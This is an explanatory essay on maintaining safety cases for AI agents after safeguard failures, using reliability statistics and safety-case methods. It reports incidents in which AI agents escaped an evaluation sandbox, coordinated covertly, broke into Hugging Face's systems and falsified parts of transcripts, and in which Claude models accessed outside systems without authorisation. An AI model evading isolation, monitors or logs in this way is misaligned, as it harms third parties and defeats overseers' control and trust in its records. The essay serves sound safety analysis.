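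Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the same separation in their tests of AI agents. They count every violation of a constraint, whether or not harm is visible, and score each one's severity separately, at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. Over 10,000 tasks, an agent with 40 low-severity violations and one with 10 high-severity violations would both score 0.999. The combined score is reasonable for comparing total harm, but a company assessing a safeguard needs the separate counts, because the first agent broke its constraints four times as often.

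The top claim, that the agent is acceptably safe, still depends on how severe the event was and why no harm followed. If a backup restored the data as planned, the backup worked, and the agent may still be acceptably safe. But no safeguard prevented the harm if the data survived only because an engineer happened to have a copy on a laptop.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. They got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Researchers from Redwood Research and the independent evaluator METR investigated the incident at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of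 agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The table separates the claims that the incident contradicted from those it did not test. The claims follow from what OpenAI intended each control to do.

| Claim | What happened | Result |
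|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet | They reached it on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed | Contradicted |
| Agents on separate tasks cannot communicate | About 1,200 did | Contradicted |
| Security monitoring detects a serious breach in time to stop it | It raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the alert that exposed the breach came on 19 July | Contradicted |
| Staff stop a run when an alert reveals serious misbehaviour | After the alert of 27 June, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | Contradicted |
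| Monitors that read the models' written reasoning detect such behaviour | They did not run on these evaluations | Not tested |
| The safeguards on OpenAI's products prevent such behaviour | OpenAI had left them off | Not tested |

The isolation failures fit all three parts of the definition. The agents tried to get out, the controls did not hold, and only the conditions are open to argument. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran, and that the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses in a supporting service. An isolation claim for this evaluation has to cover unknown weaknesses, because the evaluation was meant to measure how well the models could exploit software, and a claim that excluded such weaknesses would cover very little.

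The isolation claim was already false before the attack. In a 26 August technical report, OpenAI dates the first message on an improvised board to 12 May and the first unintended internet access through the same service to 26 May, both in earlier training runs. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Under the counting rule for harmless failures, OpenAI would have had an isolation failure to count about six weeks before the break-in. The company now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of these early signals.

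On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. If the tool is only claimed to detect such activity, it succeeded. The failure came afterwards, when on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI would therefore have been wrong to make the tool more sensitive without changing the rules for responding to it.

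The incident does not count as a demand on the monitors that read the models' reasoning, because nobody had connected them to these evaluations. In August, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring before the incident had included many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it did not say that every evaluation was covered. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is encouraging, but it comes from a replay, and OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. It should therefore be recorded as a test result rather than as evidence of performance in service.

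OpenAI had also run the evaluation without the safeguards it uses on its commercial products, so that it could measure the models' capabilities. The break-in is therefore no reason to raise the estimated failure rate of those safeguards. It does contradict any assumption that a model without its usual safeguards is safe because the test environment will contain it.

METR and OpenAI appear to disagree about whether the agents' transcripts are reliable. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two may be describing different records. The difference matters because a monitor given a false record can miss a dangerous action even when it works correctly. METR's evidence is strongest on what the agents did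 and why. Its work largely excluded OpenAI's detection and response, so the account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

Hugging Face's own safeguards performed unevenly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the attackers ran code on a machine that processed datasets and then moved into several internal clusters. This contradicts any claim that the machine was isolated from them. Hugging Face's detection system did find the intrusion before anyone knew where it came from, and the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. In the disclosure, the company could not identify the model that had powered the attack, and OpenAI did not announce its involvement until 21 July. Until then, a reader of the public record could have downgraded Hugging Face's safeguards but had no reason to examine OpenAI's.

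### What public records reveal

Incident databases have the same weakness on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 entries in two public repositories, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They excluded 255 of these, including 52 because the agent had not caused an actual failure or harm. Excluding those 52 makes sense for a study of how failures affect people, but a corpus like this will contain few of the harmless wrong passes that a company needs to count.

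The records show clearly how safeguards fail. Among the 242 incidents involving highly autonomous agents, some had no approval step for the one operation that mattered, and in others the agent inherited the authority of the person who was supposed to approve. In another case, a woman repeatedly commanded an agent to stop deleting her email, but it continued, and she lost more than 200 messages before she reached her computer and ended the program. This clearly counts as a failure of a stop command. A developer can turn each of these cases into a test, such as checking whether an agent that borrows an engineer's account can still get past the command check.

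Public incident reports are a poor guide to how often safeguards fail. Nobody knows how many dangerous actions the agents attempted, so the number of incidents can't be converted into a probability of failure on demand (pfd). Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover what became public and rarely include failures that organisations caught internally or never noticed. The counts also miss some public failures. The researchers checked 280 entries that their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the same share holds for all 2,775 such entries, the searches missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as they found.

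Neither repository records how much autonomy the agent had, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. Without knowing whether there was a checkpoint, a reader cannot tell whether a safeguard failed or never existed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants investigators to establish after an incident, including which safeguards were active at the time. A company should log which safeguards were active on the day of the failure, while engineers can still recover the settings.

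## Which safety claims a failure undermines

Suppose the engineers find the cause the next morning. The agent had sent a server a command to make a backup folder match another folder. The other folder was empty, so the server deleted everything in the backup. The check has no rule for synchronisation commands of this kind and let it through. None of the 4,602 commands in the developer's test worked this way.

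The engineers now have to work out which parts of the safety case the failure undermines: the top claim, the claim about the check, the developer's test or any of the five assumptions.

### Tracing the damage

Kelly and McDermid (2001), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe a method for finding which safety claims a change undermines. They had talked to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce and found that people struggled to see how far the effects of a single change would spread through a long written safety case. Their method therefore starts from a diagram that links each claim to the narrower claims, evidence and assumptions behind it. The engineers recognise a challenge to the safety argument, express it in the argument's terms, find its impact, choose a recovery action and repair the argument.

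A challenge to the safety case can go unrecognised because the people who see a failure are often not the people who maintain the case. An operations engineer may restore the backup, close the ticket and tell nobody else. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises work on safety cases for frontier AI for concentrating on the decision to deploy. In older safety-critical industries, engineers are supposed to maintain the case from early development until they retire the system. If the company wrote its safety case only to get the agent approved, it may well not consult the case after the failure.

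A dynamic safety case automates some of this work by linking claims to live measurements. For the operations agent, a counter could check the assumption that about ten dangerous commands arrive each day and alert the engineers when the number reaches a hundred. (The section on fixed triggers covers where to set such an alarm.) Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that AI systems need this kind of updating because an outside supplier may change the underlying model without notice. The company would then be relying on tests of a model it no longer uses.

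Live measurements cover only what somebody thought to measure. A counter of dangerous commands would have missed the synchronisation command, because the check did not recognise it as dangerous. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima) reviews several methods that update safety cases while a system runs. These methods handle changes to certain system settings, but not changes to the list of hazards or the safety requirements.

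Once the engineers know about the failure, they have to decide what it contradicts. In Kelly and McDermid's scheme, a challenge always starts at a requirement, a piece of evidence or the context, which includes the assumptions. This failure contradicts the assumption that dangerous commands in service are of the same kinds as those in the developer's test. The engineers should therefore cross out that assumption and leave the test, which did produce the reported result.

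The engineers can now trace which claims the failure affects. A challenge to a piece of evidence casts doubt on every claim above it that relies on it. A challenge to an assumption can affect more of the argument, because it casts doubt on every claim that depends on the assumption and everything beneath those claims. Here it casts doubt on the claim about the check, then on the top claim, and also on whether the test predicts what happens in service. Since the failed command deleted a backup, the engineers should also review the assumption that the company can recover from an occasional failure.

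These rules identify everything the failure may have damaged, and an engineer then has to judge which parts it actually damaged. The company restored the data from a second copy that the agent cannot reach, so the assumption about recovery still stands. Kelly and McDermid advise writing down the reasons for such decisions. Otherwise, a later reader cannot tell whether somebody examined the assumption or forgot about it.

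### Three ways to repair the argument

Kelly and McDermid choose a recovery action by asking whether people can weaken the claim, restrict the context or find more evidence. Each option leads to a different safety case for the operations agent.

| Repair | Claim about the check afterwards | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the claim | It fails on fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous commands | The company can tolerate a failure every ten days, and synchronisation commands stay rare |
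| Restrict the context | It fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands, leaving aside synchronisation commands | Something other than the check stops the agent from synchronising folders |
| Add evidence | It fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands, as before | The developer adds the missing rule, and new tests include synchronisation commands |

Weakening the claim fails here, although it is the easiest repair in theory. The company can tolerate one failure in a hundred days, so a check that may fail every ten days no longer supports the top claim. Restricting the context is the quickest repair that works, provided the company enforces the restriction by removing the agent's access to synchronisation tools. Instructing the agent not to use them would be much weaker. Gathering new evidence takes longer, and a later section covers how much the company needs.

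After tracing the damage upwards, the engineers repair the claims from the top down. They first ask whether they need to reword the highest damaged claim, which might become "The agent is acceptably safe when it acts alone without synchronisation tools." They then reword the claim about the check to match, and finally ask whether the old test is good enough for the narrower claim. This order can save effort because a reworded top claim may no longer depend on some of the damaged claims beneath it.

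A repair can also cause new damage, so Kelly and McDermid apply the same steps to every repair. If the developer adds a rule to the check, the company is running a different program from the one that passed the test. If the company removes the synchronisation tools, the agent may start copying and deleting files with separate commands. It might then issue thirty dangerous commands a day instead of the ten assumed in the safety case. At that rate, a check that only just meets its claim would fail about every 33 days.

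### The stricter rule of Assurance 2.0

Kelly and McDermid leave it to engineers to judge each suspect claim. Assurance 2.0, a more recent framework for safety cases by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, gives engineers less discretion. A claim counts as unsupported until somebody has resolved every defeater against it, and so does every claim above it, up to the top-level claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to an argument that an AI system would not create unacceptable cyber risk.

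If the engineers confirm a defeater that states the opposite of a claim, such as "the check fails on more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands", the claim is false. Other defeaters, such as "the test may not resemble service", only take away a reason for believing the claim. Confirming one of these leaves the claim unsupported, but it may still be true.

On the afternoon of the failure, the engineers did not yet know about the synchronisation command. The test conditions might not have resembled those in service, an update might have broken the check, or the software that passes commands to the check might have skipped it. While those possibilities were open, the company had no supported argument for letting the agent act alone, even if the check's true probability of failure on demand (pfd) was 1 in 5,000. The rule therefore supports the decision to remove the agent's destructive commands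 that same day, before anybody could show that the check was worse than claimed.

People can resolve a defeater by refuting it, or by confirming it and then changing the system or the argument. They can also accept it as a residual doubt, a small risk they knowingly live with. A developer in a hurry can abuse this last option by calling almost any doubt small. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference between minor and significant doubts with a claim that monitoring detects every new type of cyberattack within a day. In their example, a doubt about the speed of detection is minor. If there is significant doubt about the evidence for detection and nobody can remove it, the safety case has failed.

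The order of investigation also matters because the agent stays restricted until the engineers finish. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with the defeaters most likely to hold and easiest to examine. Replaying the failed command takes a few minutes and shows whether the current check misses it. Comparing 1,398 real commands with the 4,602 test commands may take days, so the engineers can start it in the afternoon.

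*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, based on a review of 46 papers. The record covers who raised the doubt, what event revealed it, which version of the system it concerns, where it applies and what risk remains after the repair. Stating where the doubt applies is especially useful after a failure. If the record says "Version 3 of the check passes commands that delete files by synchronising folders", engineers know exactly what to look for elsewhere. "The check is unreliable" would be too broad, and "the check missed one command on Tuesday" too narrow.

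### Confidence in a chain of claims

Assurance 2.0 also lets people put numbers on their confidence, but only after they have dealt with the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of their cyber argument, which claimed that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. The seven days included one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the system off. The calculation used three judgements about evidence and four about whether the steps of the argument hold.

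To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. If the parts are independent and the claim needs all of them, the chance that they all hold is the product of their probabilities, and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each part and gives nearly the same answer, since a total doubt of 5% allows about 0.7% per part.

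Lower input confidences give a much lower result. Barrett and colleagues first assigned confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three judgements about evidence. Multiplying everything gave a confidence of only about 20% in the claim, and the more cautious method gave zero. They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% for a part such as "the developer will switch the system off within a day", which is a forecast of what executives will do when a shutdown costs them money.

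The same arithmetic applies to the command check. The developer's test gives 99% confidence in the pfd if all five assumptions hold. For 95% confidence overall, the company needs about 99.2% confidence in each assumption. Now suppose the failure reduces its confidence in one of them, that service resembles the test, to 50%. Overall confidence falls to about 48%, however good the other four are. (How far a single failure should move such a figure is the subject of the next section.)

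These figures should not be taken too literally. Barrett and colleagues point out that multiplying makes a thorough safety case look worse than a careless one, because each stated assumption lowers the total. The method also assumes that the parts are independent and that the claim fails if any of them fails, but a claim with two separate lines of support can survive the loss of one.

### Does tracing condemn too much?

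A large safety case always has some open questions. If each one left the top claim unsupported, developers could rarely run a system. Cârlan and colleagues found 26 methods for maintaining safety cases in 65 papers published between 2000 and 2020. Most of these methods flag more claims than a change affects, and the few that avoid such false alarms handle only narrow kinds of change or system. Only two of the 26 are meant to measure how large the impact is.

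A failure like the missed synchronisation command contradicts an assumption about the operating environment. In their review, Cârlan and colleagues found no method that deals with changes of this kind, so engineers have to check by hand every argument that depends on the assumption.

Kelly and McDermid call their own rules pessimistic and leave the final decision to an engineer, because a potential impact may not be an actual one. Their example is a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond in less than 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. If someone later discovers a flaw in the analysis tool, the 2.7-second figure loses its support, but the tests alone can still support the 5-second claim, with a margin of 2.6 seconds.

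The damage was limited because the claim had a second, different kind of evidence and both results were well inside the limit. The command check's claim, by contrast, rested on one test that was only just large enough. A test of 46,000 commands would have given the company evidence for a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and a wide margin. Even that might not have helped here, because the developer could have written all 46,000 without thinking of synchronisation.

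In *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, Jaradat and Bate offer a way to measure such margins in advance. They complain that tracing flags suspect claims without showing whether the claims still hold. Their method starts with a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could together cause an accident. It then calculates how far each component's failure probability can rise before the system misses its target.

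Suppose a second company uses the same check but worries only about losing data it cannot restore. It gets ten dangerous commands a day, the check fails on 1 in 1,000 of them, and its backups fail 1 time in 50 when it needs them, so it loses data permanently about once in 5,000 days. If it can accept one such loss in 2,000 days, the check can fail on up to 1 in 400 dangerous commands before the top claim fails. After a failure, its engineers can ask the much easier question of whether the check could be failing two and a half times as often as they thought.

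The calculation needs a believable failure probability for every component. Cârlan and colleagues note that this method works only for hardware. After an unexplained software failure, engineers can no longer trust the probability they would have put into the formula. They can still calculate how unreliable the check would have to be to undermine the safety claim, but they don't yet know how unreliable it is.

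So the objection succeeds against treating a flagged claim as refuted, but it is much less convincing against suspending the claim during an investigation. How disruptive a suspension is depends mostly on how long the investigation takes, and the company's engineers could probably clear three of their five assumptions within an hour. For a safety case of several hundred pages, it would be reasonable to apply the strict rule only to claims that permit irreversible actions, such as deleting data.

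### When the top claim survives

A serious failure can leave the top claim intact if that claim rests mainly on something else. If the agent's account could delete only temporary files, a broken check would make the claim about the check false, but the agent would still be acceptably safe because it could do little harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment, the risk that its models pursue harmful aims of their own, into eight claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed). Claims 2 to 4 concern how misaligned the models are likely to be. Claims 5 and 6 are that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model is likely, or at least somewhat likely, to be mitigated. Controls such as monitoring and isolated test environments mostly support claims 5 and 6.

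Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

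If one of Anthropic's monitors had failed that month, Claims 5 and 6 would have lost support. The conclusion that risk was low would have lost little, but this is only partly reassuring, because it means the monitors were adding little to the case for safety. If later models are capable enough to do serious harm unnoticed, Claim 1 will fail and the argument will rest on the other claims. A monitoring failure that hardly mattered in July could then be a good reason to withdraw the top claim, even if nothing else has happened to the monitor.

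Anthropic lists among its limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly as models grow. In the same report, it also assessed the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That threshold does not measure covert capabilities, but the possibility that the models had crossed it is still a reason not to rely for long on their limits. The company that runs the operations agent should likewise reopen its old failure records whenever it gives the agent wider access.

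A safeguard's failure threatens the top claim more when that claim depends directly on the safeguard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes such a case in the same document. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

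### How doubt spreads sideways

So far, the failure has undermined only claims connected to it in the diagram. Kelly and McDermid warn that the diagram does not show some links, because two pieces of evidence on separate branches may depend on the same data. Suppose the company's safety case for another agent, which manages customer accounts, cites a different test of a different check. If the same engineer wrote the test commands for both, both sets may omit synchronisation, and neither diagram would reveal this.

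Hidden links like this do the most harm when a company relies on several safeguards at once. Suppose a dangerous command runs only if it gets past two checks, each with a pfd of 1 in 100. If the checks fail independently, 1 in 10,000 dangerous commands will run.

Now suppose that 10% of each check's failures come from a shared cause that makes both fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Each check fails on 1 in 100 demands, so the shared cause makes both fail on 1 in 1,000. The remaining failures, 9 in 1,000 for each check, are independent, so they coincide on about 8 in 100,000 demands. In total, both checks fail together on about 108 in 100,000 demands, or roughly 1 in 925. That is about eleven times as often as if all their failures were independent.

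| Share of each check's failures with a common cause | Dangerous commands that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 925 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Adding a third check barely helps if the same cause affects it too. With a 10% share, the combined figure improves only from about 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,000, because the shared cause can make all three fail. The company would do better to spend the money on finding and removing the shared cause, since halving the share to 5% improves the figure for the original two checks to about 1 in 1,700.

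A failure of one check can also reduce trust in the other. With the same numbers, the second check fails on 1 in 100 of the commands that the first one missed if the checks are independent, but on about 11 in 100 if there is a 10% common-cause share. After the first check misses a command, the engineers should therefore replay it on the second, even if the second never received it.

AI safeguards can fail from a shared cause in many ways. If both checks use the same language model, they may both classify synchronisation as a harmless way to copy files. Two models from different developers may have learned the same mistake from the same public documentation. A common supplier can update both checks on the same night. Barrett and colleagues add that claims about separate parts of a safety process may depend on the same team, budget and research. In their cyber example, detecting an attack and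 deciding to switch the system off could both depend on these.

Even a human reviewer may not be an independent safeguard. If the reviewer reads another check's verdict before deciding, a wrong verdict can lead the reviewer to make the same mistake. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided would reduce this risk, but it would also slow the work down.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Because the evaluations shared a supplier, a single failure justified doubt about every evaluation that the partner had built,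 including those in which nobody had yet found an incident. Four incidents in evaluations from unrelated suppliers would have suggested four separate problems.

Anthropic's search for other cases shows how hard it can be to tell how far the doubt extends. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found no further case of similar or worse severity. That result limits the doubt considerably, though a Claude model reviewing transcripts of other Claude models may share some of their blind spots.

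The incidents also undermined claims unrelated to the supplier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also covers a separate incident in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, blames a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Fixing the network settings restores the claim that the models cannot reach the internet, but not a claim that they would behave well if they did. Anthropic had described both traits in earlier system cards, so the claim about their behavior should already have been in some doubt.

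The 10% in the worked example is an assumption, and a company should measure the overlap between its own checks, which it can do by running both on the same 4,602 dangerous commands. With a pfd of 1 in 100, each check should miss about 46. The company should expect both to miss at most one of the same commands if the checks are independent, and about five if they have a 10% common-cause share. High agreement on harmless commands would not show how much the checks' failures overlap, and neither would a test that leaves out the kind of command both miss.

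A company that buys its checks may also be unable to find out what those checks have in common. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. It finds that such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which it could build into its own safety case, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one. A company can at least ask each supplier which model its check uses, who wrote the tests and whether the supplier will announce updates. If a supplier refuses to answer, the company should assume that the two checks together may be no more reliable than the better one alone, rather than multiply their failure probabilities.

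## How much one failure should reduce confidence

The engineers learned which claims to doubt by tracing the failure, but not how strongly to doubt them. A little arithmetic shows that one failure is evidence against a safety claim but does not by itself prove the claim false. Two managers at the company each get part of this wrong. One argues that the developer's claim that the check was safe must be false because the check failed. The other replies that every safeguard fails now and then, so one failure proves nothing.

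### What a single failure proves

The first manager forgets that the claim allows for failures, as long as they are rarer than 1 in 1,000. A check with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of handling 1,000 dangerous commands in a row correctly, and so a 63% chance of failing at least once. Over the 1,398 dangerous commands that the company's check received in service, the chance of at least one failure rises to 75%.

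Even a check that fails a tenth as often as claimed would have a 13% chance of failing at least once in 140 days. A company that saw such a failure could wrongly announce that the claim was false.

The second manager overlooks that bad checks fail more often than good ones. Suppose the company's check is either good, with a pfd of 1 in 2,000, or bad, with a pfd of 1 in 200. The bad check is ten times as likely to fail on any dangerous command. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, a failure multiplies the odds that the company has the bad check by ten. If the company had thought the good check ten times as likely beforehand, it should now consider the two equally likely.

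A clean demand, meaning one on which the check works, moves the odds slightly the other way. The good check blocks 99.95% of dangerous commands and the bad one blocks 99.5%, so it takes about 510 clean demands to cancel one failure. A single failure is therefore strong evidence, and how much confidence should remain after it depends mostly on how much clean evidence the company already has.

### How many clean demands a claim needs

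The rule of thumb behind the developer's test follows from a check's chance of passing. A check with a pfd of *p* passes a test of *n* demands with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For 99% confidence, a check that only just misses the target should have at most a 1% chance of passing. Setting e^(−*np*) to 0.01 gives *np* = ln 100, or about 4.6, so the tester needs 4.6/*p* clean demands. For 95% confidence, *np* = ln 20, or about 3, so the tester needs 3/*p*. For a target of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 clean demands.

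The 99% describes the test, not the particular check that passed it. Suppose a developer has built 1,000 checks, of which 990 have a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 and ten are perfect. About ten of the 990 pass the test by luck, and all ten perfect checks pass. A check that passes therefore has only an even chance of being perfect.

To get a probability for one particular check, an assessor has to start with a prior distribution, which states how likely each possible pfd is before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each clean demand multiplies the weight on a pfd of *p* by 1 − *p*, and each failure multiplies it by *p*. After *r* failures in *n* demands, the weight is proportional to *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ. This is a Beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *n* − *r* + 1, and its mean is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

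With this prior, 4,602 clean demands give a 99% probability that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, gives 4,603.

### Littlewood and Wright's stopping rules

The same calculation can handle failures. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked this out because of a real software-based system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its required pfd of 1 in 1,000 was fairly modest because other protection backed it up, including a simple secondary system without software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, report the same target for the software-based system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, and a stricter 1 in 10,000 for its hardwired backup.

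The reactor's licence rested on qualitative arguments, but the utility also volunteered a statistical test. The system had to handle 5,000 realistic emergencies on the utility's simulator without a failure. If it failed once, the regulator would insist on a repair and then count only emergencies handled without failure after the repair. The open question was how long the next test should be.

One proposal was to repeat the original test after a failure. Littlewood and Wright point out that this ignores the evidence from the failure, although it seemed cautious because it also gave the system no credit for the demands it had handled before failing. A developer who keeps restarting the same test will eventually pass, whatever the system's true probability of failure on demand (pfd). For example, a system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes a test of 4,602 demands about once in a hundred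 attempts.

They proposed two replacements. The bound rule requires a 99% probability that the pfd (probability of failure on demand) is below 1 in 1,000. The prediction rule requires a probability of about 99% that the system will handle its next 46 demands without failing. They chose 46 so that both rules require 4,602 demands if none fail. The totals below include the failed demands.

| Failures so far | Total demands under the bound rule | Total demands under the prediction rule |
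|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the bound rule requires 6,635 − 1,000 = 5,635 further clean demands. Restarting the original test would require only 4,602, which is too lenient. The two are equal when the failure comes on demand 2,033. After a later failure, the bound rule is more lenient than a restart, and a failure on the very last demand of the test adds only 2,033. (Littlewood and Wright's own example of a failure on demand 1,200 contains a misprint: it gives 5,335 further demands, but 6,635 − 1,200 is 5,435.)

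Only the total numbers of demands and failures matter, not their order. This helps a developer who tests commands in batches, such as all the deletions and then all the overwrites. The position of the first failure means nothing in such a test, so the developer should finish all 4,602 commands before counting failures. If there was one, the bound rule requires another 2,033 commands.

Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule for safety-critical systems. People who run a reactor want to know whether it will get through the coming year, and they can't work that out from a 99% probability that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. There is still a 1% chance that the pfd is anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1, and the bound rule doesn't show where in that range it is likely to be. The prediction rule averages over all these possibilities.

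The prediction rule is also stricter after every failure. The predicted chance of a failure over a short period is roughly proportional to the mean estimate of the probability of failure on demand, which is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* failures in *n* demands. A first failure doubles the numerator, so the system needs about twice as many demands in total to bring the estimate back down. Even if the failure comes on demand 4,602, the rule requires 4,627 more, slightly more than the original test.

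Neither rule counts the repair as an improvement. Littlewood and Wright assume that the probability of failure on demand stays the same, because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to it, and they admit that a bad repair could raise it. The next section discusses whether the repaired system still counts as the same system.

### The command check's record

The company's check failed on its 6,000th demand, counting test and service together. The table compares this with a check that failed on its 1,000th demand, using the uniform prior for both.

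| | Failure on demand 1,000 | Failure on demand 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, just before | 63% | 99.8% |
| The same, just after | 26% | 98.3% |
| Mean estimate of the pfd, just before | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 6,001 |
| The same, just after | 1 in 501 | 1 in 3,001 |
| Further clean demands under the bound rule | 5,635 | 635 |
| Further clean demands if the test restarts | 4,602 | 4,602 |
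| Further clean demands under the prediction rule | 8,229 | 3,229 |

The early failure leaves the claim unsupported, while the late one reduces confidence in it only slightly. A check with a probability of failure on demand of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have failed about six times in 6,000 demands, so one failure is still a good record. But 98.3% confidence is below the 99% that the company wanted, so the claim needs more support before it meets that standard again. It would still have met a 95% threshold, so anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the failure can get the result they prefer. How high the threshold should be depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.

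At ten dangerous commands a day, 635 further demands take about 64 days, 3,229 about 323 and 4,602 about 460. A restart is the most lenient of the three after the early failure and the strictest after the late one, because it discards all earlier results, good or bad.

The failure had a much larger effect on next year's forecast than the drop from 99.8% to 98.3% suggests. The company's chance of getting through the next year's 3,650 or so dangerous commands without a failure was 62% just before it and 39% just after. This is a good argument for Littlewood and Wright's preference, since the company's customers would want to know the forecast.

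All these figures treat the test and the service record as one sample, but the engineers now know that the test contained no synchronisation commands of the kind that failed. If they count only the service record, confidence falls from 75% to 41%, and the prediction rule requires 7,831 further clean demands, or more than two years of service. Discarding the test completely is probably too harsh, because it still covers most other kinds of command. But the decision to include or exclude the test changes the figures far more than the failure does, and choosing a different stopping rule cannot settle whether to include it.

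### When the evidence still supports a weaker claim

After a failure, the record may no longer support a strict claim but still give ample support to a weaker one. The rule of thumb also applies to records with failures, but with a larger numerator. Dividing the numerator in the table by the target probability of failure on demand (pfd) gives the approximate total number of demands needed.

| Failures | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
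|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

With one failure in 6,000 demands, the lowest failure rate the company can claim at 99% confidence is 6.6/6,000, or about 1 in 900. Just before the failure, it was 4.6/6,000, or about 1 in 1,300. So the evidence now falls just short of supporting the claim of 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose the company moves the agent to "acts with approval" and limits its work so that one person has time to read every destructive command. If that person catches nine out of ten of the dangerous commands the check misses, the check needs a pfd of only 1 in 100 to keep the combined rate at 1 in 1,000. Showing this at 99% confidence with one failure takes about 660 demands in total. The company has 6,000, and its service record alone is long enough.

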